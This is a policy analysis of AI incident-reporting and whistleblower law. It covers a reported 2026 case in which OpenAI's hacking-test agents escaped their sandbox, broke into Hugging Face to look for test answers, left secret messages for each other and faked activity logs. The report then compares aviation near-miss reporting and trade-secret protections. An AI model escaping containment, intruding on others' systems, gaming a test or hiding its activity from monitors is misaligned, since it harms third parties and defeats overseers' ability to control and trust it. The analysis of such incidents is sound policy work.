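| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code |
| **Harm required** | Death, injury or damage above $1 billion, except where a model deceives its developer | Close to California's definition | Death or serious harm, including to property; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
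| **A model hacks another company and nobody is injured** | Seldom reportable | Seldom reportable | Reportable within five days under the code, if the breach is serious |

A developer could argue that the code goes further than the Act on cybersecurity breaches. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them, so a breach that caused no serious harm might trigger the code's reporting deadline but not the Act's legal duty to report.

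### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack, with its usual safety filters switched off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents were meant to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open access to the internet. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might store the answers to the test.

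Hugging Face reconstructed the incident and counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which seemed to be connected with hacking tests, and found no sign that they had accessed other customer content.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

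OpenAI announced the incident 12 days after the recorded activity began, sooner than SB 53 would have required had it applied. The lack of a reporting duty therefore probably delayed disclosure very little, but it had a greater effect on what OpenAI had to reveal. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

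At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the definition supports his view.

The definition covering model weights requires death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either. The loss-of-control definition also requires an injury, though it otherwise fits the incident almost exactly, since OpenAI's agents left the environment it had confined them to and attacked another company. SB 53 lists cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight under catastrophic risk, but the harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The known harm to Hugging Face was far below those thresholds.

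If a developer lost control of a model and it destroyed $900 million of another company's data without hurting anyone, none of these three definitions would apply. Loss of control counts only if it injures someone, and property damage counts only above $1 billion.

Snow's conclusion is more debatable under the definition about deception, the only one that requires no harm. SB 53 excludes evaluations only in this definition, and only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning those designed to see whether a model will deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting rules as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but both overstate the exclusion.

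METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to undermine its oversight, or that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The second reply is stronger because SB 53 doesn't say how to measure such an increase. The developer also makes the first judgement privately, when it decides whether to file a report.

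Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings. Cal OES did not change its position afterwards. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

### Should developers have to report near misses?

The spokesperson has a point, because if developers had to report every loss of control, officials could spend their time on harmless cases and miss a serious one. OpenAI has told California's Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been as minor as an agent misusing a shared software service.

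Reports also contain company secrets. A useful account of how an agent escaped describes a weakness in the company's security, possibly one it hasn't fixed, and often includes details of how the company trains its models. Each additional report is another document that someone could steal from a government office.

Legislators narrowed certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm" to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the narrowed bill, while Anthropic supported it.

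The case for reporting near misses is that the harm from an escape depends partly on luck. The agents that reached Hugging Face were looking for test answers. With a different goal, they might have used the same sandbox flaw to do much more damage, and the lesson for other developers would have been the same. SB 53's findings describe timely reporting as essential so that authorities learn of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a definition that mostly requires an injury serves that purpose badly.

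Voluntary disclosure has been incomplete and often late. By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control, about a third of the number it gave investigators, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. KQED notes that most other developers had disclosed no containment failures by late July, which could mean that they had none or that they did not disclose them.

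The arguments about workload and secrecy are also weaker than they first appear. Even a small technical staff could handle eighty reports of a few paragraphs each. SB 53 already keeps incident reports from the public, so a wider duty to report would expose secrets mainly to officials.

A narrower rule, requiring a developer to report whenever its model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's systems, could meet most of the objections. It would have covered the Hugging Face case but not an agent that misbehaved harmlessly inside its sandbox. The engineer's company would also have had to report.

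A company can report only what it notices. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did. A wider reporting duty would do little good at a company that doesn't watch its own agents closely.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, and he was running for Congress at the time. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, the yearly review described in the committee's analysis covers only the definitions of frontier developer and frontier model. California would need new legislation to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

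### What OpenAI asked for, and what California sued over

On 22 August 2026, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get around other companies' security and compromise confidential information. It also wanted cybersecurity duties to cover all of development, with particular attention to models that try to evade internal controls. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* sets out these proposals, which concern how developers guard their models rather than what they must report to the state.

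OpenAI did not notice its own agents' attack, and better monitoring would address that. But if the reporting threshold stayed the same, a company could detect many more escapes and still report none of them.

Some coverage presented the request as a reversal, while Diario TI calls OpenAI's new position a change of emphasis. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, according to Mission Local, but its earlier position on SB 53 is less clear. Its August 2025 letter to Newsom discussed the cost of fragmented state rules but, as Diario TI points out, never named SB 53.

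On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. That standard is far broader than SB 53's, but OpenAI applies it itself and can change it.

Two months later, on 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, neither of which is SB 53.

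One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it said it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. He says the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and failed to follow its internal policies. The other concerns public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

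Bonta wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation he proves. SB 53 allows far larger penalties, but he would presumably have struggled to claim that OpenAI failed to report an incident that another state office had publicly said was below the threshold.

The complaint also shows that a regulator may need subpoenas to get information a company has no duty to volunteer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications", and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the state's investigations.

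OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court had ruled on the allegations when these accounts appeared.

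### What an employee can report if her company had no duty

An employee can't report a breach of a duty her company doesn't have. If someone at OpenAI had told the Attorney General in late July that the company had not reported the Hugging Face attack to Cal OES, then on Snow's reading she would have been describing lawful conduct.

California's general whistleblower law might still have protected her, because its protection depends on what she had reasonable cause to believe. In July she could have argued that the definition about deception applied. After 10 August that would have been harder, because a senior official had publicly said that the attack fell below the threshold. An official who interprets a reporting duty narrowly can therefore also limit what insiders can safely report.

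Bonta's lawsuit could again widen what employees can report. If the court agrees that unsafe testing is an unfair business practice or a public nuisance, employees at other companies will be able to report such testing as a violation even if no incident meets SB 53's definition. Until then, his complaint is evidence that the state's chief lawyer considers such testing unlawful, which may help an employee show that her belief was reasonable.

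The hypothetical engineer should look for signs that the agent hid what it was doing, because the only definition that requires no harm involves deception. If the agent only exploited a gap in the network restrictions, it probably deceived nobody. If it altered logs or switched off an alert, the incident comes closer to meeting that definition, though she would still have to argue that it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception should not apply, because the agent escaped during training. She should also find out when staff discovered the escape, because the company does not miss the reporting deadline until 15 days after that.

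An employee who writes to the EU AI Office should check whether her company has signed the code of practice. A signatory that takes more than five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach has missed a deadline it agreed to, which is easier to show than a failure to manage risk.

She could also report to Cal OES directly. Its portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public. But the office is required to review only developers' reports, and may ignore hers. SB 53's employee protections don't list Cal OES as a recipient, so for protection she would have to rely on the general whistleblower law and on having a violation to report.

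Other states have asked OpenAI to go further than the law does. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to the company after the breach, calling on it to protect employees who report "unlawful or harmful conduct", according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The word "harmful" would cover a near miss that broke no law. But the letter is only a request, so an employee fired for such a report could not use it as grounds to sue OpenAI.

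## What confidentiality gains in reports and cooperation

The law requires few reports of near misses, so a receiving body has to persuade people to report the rest, and confidentiality is part of what it can offer them. Insiders give information in exchange for protection from retaliation, and developers give evidence in exchange for protection from publicity, penalties or the loss of their secrets.

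The Hugging Face attack shows how much a developer's cooperation can depend on who is asking. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, within limits, but California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI gave him little, even under subpoena. OpenAI had good reason to be more guarded with an office that could sue it. For 50 years, US aviation has dealt with the same problem by having one agency collect reports and another punish violations.

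### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

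The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, opened a reporting programme in spring 1975. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, it had received no reports after six months. But Eisenbraun (1980) says in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which implies that the FAA had received at least a few. Pilots distrusted the agency, and some believed it had manipulated or left out data they had given to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. The Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that the reports could not go to the agency.

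NASA, which studied human error in aviation and had no power to punish pilots, designed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system began operating on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that the FAA has since said its own enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the programme.

The change of recipient seems to have mattered a great deal because, according to the NASA paper *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA's failed programme had already offered reporters a limited waiver of discipline. But other things changed too. Pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the new system to their members after winning a promise that the database would not name airlines or aircraft models.

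Immunity also affected how many reports came in. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA ran a programme for reporting near misses between aircraft. It withdrew the programme's immunity after about a year, and Eisenbraun says reports then fell so far that the FAA abandoned the programme.

### What happens to a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's rules describe the process:

1. Two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how to handle it.
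2. If the report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. In both cases the reporter's name stays on the report.
3. If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to whoever has the authority to fix it.
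4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
5. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
6. NASA destroys the original. It publishes some reports, without identifying details, in a database that anyone can search.

A report to NASA therefore starts out confidential and becomes anonymous once NASA returns the strip. After that, NASA can't reveal the reporter's name, even under pressure, but it also can't ask more questions, which makes the report harder to check. Fewer than 20% of reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

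The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The FAA funds the reporting system, so it is not neutral, but pilots' unions would presumably have protested loudly if NASA had exposed one of their members.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. In the system's first quarter it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts, according to Billings, who managed the project. The FAA and others replied to 108 of these alerts and were taking action on 70.

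In one early case, confidential reports led the FAA to change a procedure near Las Vegas. On a moonless night, a controller had cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet. Worried about the terrain, the pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report about the same area, and it told the FAA about the problem.

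### What the immunity covers

The FAA may not use a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. But it can still learn of the same violation from another source, such as another pilot. It will then investigate and may record a violation. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it waives the fine or licence suspension if four conditions hold:

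- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The immunity was originally much broader, since one report protected everyone involved in the incident. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but that immunity had blocked another 116. He added that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

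John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, disputed Bond's evidence. He found that in about 28% of the blocked cases the FAA had not asked NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed, and that another 40% involved faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. Bond settled for a compromise that kept immunity for the person who reported but removed it from everyone else involved and from repeat offenders.

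Reports grew to about 32,000 a year by 1997, roughly ten times the early figure, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Corrie, 1997). Supporters of the old rule had feared that reports would stop coming in. Other factors, such as more flights or better publicity, may have driven the growth, but it is hard to argue that people would report only if they had blanket immunity.

### Report volumes and safety

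By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent out over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA says in a newsletter that it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although the same newsletter lists 8,846 for February 2026. Some reports are copies that airlines send from their internal reporting systems, so the total doesn't show how many people decided to trust NASA.

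The number of reports shows that people are willing to file them, but not that the reports are accurate. According to the FAA's guidance on the database, NASA does not investigate a report unless it sends an alert about it. The guidance also warns that some people may report to reduce their blame for a violation, and that many incidents go unreported.

The FAA now recommends using the reports to identify hazards that need further study. It advises against using them to measure trends, because an increase in reports could mean either more danger or more willingness to report. In 1979, supporters thought spotting trends was one of the system's greatest potential strengths.

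NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable". It credits the system with contributing considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule and playing an important part in new methods of training crews to work together. But in 1979 the system's own advisory subcommittee, though strongly supportive, admitted that the system had not yet caused significant organisational changes in aviation. Corrie reports that a later evaluation by the FAA and NASA found that the alert process needed improvement.

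Railways offer better evidence of an effect on safety. The Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which NASA also helps to run, began as a pilot in 2007 and became a standing programme in 2014 (Federal Railroad Administration, 2026). Employees at participating railroads can report near misses without fear of discipline. NASA removes the identifying details, and a team of workers, managers and federal officials proposes corrections.

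*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) studied four railroad pilot sites over 12 years. Derailments fell at three sites, injuries at one and disciplinary hearings at two, and safety culture improved at all four. At one site, derailments caused by human error fell by 41%. The results are encouraging, but four sites is a small sample, and railroads that join such a programme may already be trying harder to improve. The federal agency that funds the programme commissioned the evaluation, and a member of the agency's staff co-wrote it.

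### How well the comparison fits AI

People who report aviation incidents are hard to identify because there are so many of them. A pilot who describes a misunderstood clearance could be one of thousands, especially if the report doesn't name the airline. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, so an expert might recognise one from a description of its training methods. If the receiving body also removed the details of those methods, other developers would learn little from the report.

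*Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) lists confidentiality at smaller railroads among the programme's weaknesses. The hypothetical engineer would have the same problem.

She would also be reporting a different kind of problem. About 70% of the reports in NASA's database in 1979 contained information about human error. People often described their own mistakes, though Bond said that an observer or third party had reported six in ten of the incidents that involved human error. But an AI insider often accuses her own managers of a deliberate decision, and they have more reason to look for her than a pilot has to look for whoever reported his missed radio call.

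The FAA can promise a pilot immunity because it would otherwise impose the penalty itself. A state attorney general cannot stop a company from firing an engineer, although the engineer may be able to sue afterwards. The railway programme is a closer model, because the employer agrees not to discipline people for what they report. An AI developer could sign a similar agreement with its staff and the body that receives the reports. The developer would probably be more willing to protect an engineer who admits to misconfiguring a sandbox than one who says her managers ignored the risk.

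Both NASA and the FAA exclude the cases that would worry an AI regulator most. NASA tells people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes, because it passes these on with the reporter's name. Under the same rule, the engineer's report that an agent had broken into another company's server might go to prosecutors with her name on it. A channel for AI incidents would need to protect people who report serious harm, so it can't simply copy the aviation rules.

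Developers also have less reason to report than pilots do. Another pilot or an air traffic controller may have seen a pilot's mistake, so filing a report is an easy precaution. If an agent escapes and nobody outside the company notices, the company may reasonably expect no consequences for staying silent.

### What deters AI insiders

Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, alleges the kind of treatment that insiders fear. He sued the company, which makes the Grok chatbot, in a California state court in June 2026, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). When eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* appeared, no court had tested his claims, and neither xAI nor its parent company SpaceX had responded to them.

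Kim joined xAI in 2024 and later led work on research tools for Grok. He says he repeatedly warned executives that releasing Grok without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law, promote discrimination and help people develop weapons of mass destruction. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who supervised him, ignored Elon Musk's instructions to put safety processes in place. According to Financial Express, Kim also alleges that Ba tried to avoid an audit required under European rules by misrepresenting figures about a coding model. Ba allegedly dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present his safety findings.

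By his own account, Kim raised his concerns inside the company and under his own name, so confidentiality could not have protected him. He also had fewer places to report than he would have today, because when he lost his job the EU AI Office had not yet opened its whistleblower tool and SB 53 had not taken effect. If his allegations are true, he might have reported the alleged misrepresentation through a confidential external channel and kept his job. Even if they are false, the case may discourage his former colleagues from reporting, since they can see that he left in September and was only starting a lawsuit the following June.

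One lawsuit can't show how common retaliation is in AI companies. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is another possible but disputed example.

Besides fearing retaliation, insiders may be deterred by doubt that government would act on what they say, a doubt that the respondents to AIWI's survey expressed. Confidentiality makes reporting less dangerous, but it doesn't give insiders a reason to think that reporting will help. NASA deals with this partly by publishing a monthly newsletter of excerpts from reports, so that pilots can see that somebody reads them. An AI office could do something similar, though it would have to leave out more detail.

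### Does confidentiality let developers off too lightly?

A developer that can report an incident secretly and without penalty has less reason to prevent the next one. It may treat reporting as a substitute for fixing the problem, and the public will not know enough to object. Bond made much the same complaint about pilots, who he said could escape punishment even for offences "committed in full public view".

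Programmes of this kind can also become too lenient. Airline employees can report their own violations to their employer and the FAA through a separate scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program. An FAA inspector's complaint that the scheme had accepted a report about a fatal accident prompted the government audit described in *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). On the railways, Multer and colleagues found that companies had trouble making and tracking corrections, and that managers often did not take responsibility for the programme. Only 15.5% of the corrections were engineering changes, while 43.5% were administrative or organisational.

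These are good reasons to attach conditions to leniency, but not to abandon it. Suppose a developer faces a $1 million penalty if a regulator discovers an incident, and thinks the chance of discovery is one in five. Staying silent costs it $200,000 on average. If the penalty for a self-reported incident is $150,000, reporting is cheaper, and the developer still has nearly as much reason as before to prevent the incident. The regulator also learns about it for certain, instead of one time in five.

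If the penalty for hiding an incident is $1 million and the chance of discovery is one in fifty, staying silent costs a developer $20,000 on average. The regulator would then have to waive almost the whole penalty to get a report, which would leave the developer little reason to prevent the incident. Leniency therefore works best when companies expect to be caught. Insiders who report make discovery more likely, so protecting them also gives developers a reason to report first.

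The FAA's conditions limit the damage to deterrence in other ways. The ten-day deadline stops a pilot from waiting to see whether anyone noticed. People who break rules deliberately get no waiver. The FAA can still record a violation when it waives the penalty, so a second violation within five years can bring a penalty. The growth in reports after 1979 suggests that people will accept conditions like these. But that evidence comes from individuals, and companies may respond differently because they have lawyers, shareholders and competitors to consider.

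The FAA grants its waiver whether or not anything is repaired, perhaps because a pilot who misheard a clearance usually has nothing to repair. An AI developer does have something to repair, so a receiving body should make leniency depend on fixing the fault by a set date and letting someone outside the company check the work. The receiving body could still keep the technical details secret.

Under such terms, the engineer's company could have avoided most or all of the penalty for the break-in by reporting it within ten days. It would have lost that leniency when it restarted the run with looser restrictions.

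## What trade secrets and confidentiality agreements allow a reporter to disclose

The engineer's two configuration files are her best evidence, and her company would almost certainly call them trade secrets. If she gives them to an outsider, the company could sue her under trade secret law, sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, or fire her. A law that removes one of these risks often leaves the others. Her risk also depends on who gets the files, because she can show a state prosecutor things she can't safely show a journalist or even a safety expert.

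### Giving secrets to a regulator

In the United States, the main protection is a clause in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). It gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A suspicion is enough, so a reporter would keep the immunity even if investigators later found no violation. The clause also covers contractors, whom California's whistleblower laws leave out.

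A company's confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors must mention the immunity or refer to a policy that does. If they do neither, the company can still sue, but it can't recover its lawyers' fees or the extra damages that courts award for wilful theft.

"Federal, state or local" officials presumably means American ones, so the engineer might have no immunity if she uploaded her files to the EU AI Office's website, even if the staff there understood them better than anyone in a state office.

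The immunity also does not expressly cancel a confidentiality agreement. American courts are often reluctant to enforce one against someone who reported wrongdoing to the government, but they consider how much material that person took. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against an employee who had copied almost eleven gigabytes of her employer's data for a fraud case. The court did not decide whether public policy could excuse a whistleblower who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but it said that any such exception would require the whistleblower to justify why she reasonably needed the documents. The engineer could justify taking two files that show a single change much more easily than taking a whole folder.

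Her job is harder to protect. California's Section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations, but it exempts employers who act against someone for breaching trade secret confidentiality. The company could argue that it fired her for handing over the files, not for making a report. She could reduce this risk by describing the change in her own words and telling the Attorney General which files to subpoena.

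That could take a long time if the company resists. OpenAI denies stonewalling California's investigation into its agents and says it briefed the Attorney General's office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). The state disagrees. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit might produce a fuller account through discovery, in which each side must give the other its evidence. If the two sides settle early, the public may never see that account.

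An insider who thinks her company misled its investors can report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award.

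In July 2024, two months after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's contracts. They alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. No penalty or settlement is publicly known. The SEC rarely comments on its investigations, so it is unclear whether the agency dropped the complaint, never took it up, or is still working on it.

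Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, someone who reports a breach to a recognised authority, including an EU body such as the AI Office, does not violate any duty of secrecy if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This protects her against both contract and trade secret claims, and the company can't make her waive it. She also isn't liable for how she got the information, unless she committed a separate crime such as hacking. The authority may use the trade secrets only as far as it needs to follow up her report.

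A European reporter is still protected only for disclosures that are "necessary". If she sent the AI Office all of the company's training code to prove that one setting had changed, she would risk losing protection for disclosing the code that wasn't needed to prove it.

### Asking a lawyer first

The American immunity also covers disclosing secrets in confidence to a lawyer for the same limited purpose. The engineer could show a lawyer both files, ask whether they suggest a violation, and let the lawyer make the report without naming her. If she sued the company for retaliation, she could use the secrets in court, provided she filed them under seal.

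A reporter might have to prove that she qualifies for the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer, he said, to report wrongdoing. The federal judge refused to dismiss the case at the outset because nothing yet showed what the documents contained or whether he had used them for anything else. A reporter who takes documents should keep a list of what she took and why, and give copies only to her lawyer.

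Europe's Whistleblower Directive requires governments to make independent advice available to people considering a report, but it doesn't list lawyers among those who can receive a report. What an employee may show her lawyer therefore depends mainly on her country's rules about professional secrecy, and she should ask about them before handing over documents.

### Evaluators and journalists

METR's staff could probably tell from the configuration files whether the restart was reckless, and sooner than most prosecutors could. But the American immunity covers disclosures to government officials and attorneys, and an independent evaluator is neither. The immunity does allow a secret to reach an official "indirectly", so the engineer could claim that she gave METR the files to pass on, though a court might not agree. It would probably be safer for her lawyer to hire the evaluator as an expert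 bound by the lawyer's duty of confidentiality.

The Whistleblower Directive doesn't treat evaluators as authorities either, but it lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. If a European developer appointed an evaluator, employees could take technical evidence directly to people who understand it. In most other cases, an employee needs the developer's permission to share its secrets with an evaluator.

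No American immunity covers disclosures to a journalist. The First Amendment often protects a newspaper that publishes information someone else took unlawfully, but the source can still be sued. Insiders who honor their confidentiality agreements can give a journalist little more than general warnings. In 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the "Right to Warn" signatories for giving few details, which the signatories blamed on confidentiality agreements. Readers could not tell whether the signatories had seen something alarming or merely disagreed with management.

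European law allows more disclosure. An employee may go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not acted appropriately within three months, or six in some cases. She may go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority is unlikely to deal with it effectively. An unsafe training run with six weeks left might count as an imminent danger, but only if it also breached a law the directive covers.

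### Practices that are dangerous but lawful

If the engineer knows that her company broke no law when it restarted the run, she has no violation to suspect, so the American immunity does not protect her, however great the danger. SB 53 forbids developers to use a contract to stop covered employees from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but it does not expressly protect them from a trade secret claim under federal law. New York's general whistleblower law, which covers serious dangers to the public, protects employees from retaliation but does not expressly protect them from such a claim either. A lawyer could argue that a disclosure protected by state law can't be theft, but that argument is untested, so the engineer would be taking a risk by relying on it.

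She could instead leave the trade secrets out. Information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it. A competitor would gain little from learning that managers loosened a safeguard four days after an escape, but might gain a great deal from the settings themselves. Confidentiality agreements often cover everything the company hasn't published, though, so the company might still sue her for breach of contract.

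European law narrows the gap in two ways. The Whistleblower Directive covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as well as conduct that breaks them, so an employee could argue that her company was exploiting a loophole in the AI Act. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has an exception for people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest, and "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" could include things that are legal. However, this exception only protects her against a trade secret claim, so the company might still be able to fire her.

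US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who tell federal officials about a substantial and specific danger from AI, whether or not the danger breaks a law. The bill had not passed by the autumn of 2026.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been in contact with outside safety researchers. No whistleblower law clearly protects such contact. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account from both sides.

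Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper, with Jasmine Wang as a co-author, about "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. They argued that developers should preserve it because it lets people see how a model makes decisions. By summer 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and in August Balesni and others wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni says he shared it with Greenblatt, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

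Greenblatt also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, as a contractor METR hired to help analyse the agents' logs. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak, whom OpenAI had assigned to work with METR, said inside the company that METR would not get enough access. He communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

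On 1 September the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date of the firings as 1 October.

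The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons:

- Korbak says the company told him that he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels".
- Balesni says it told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.
- Wang says it told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, she says, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

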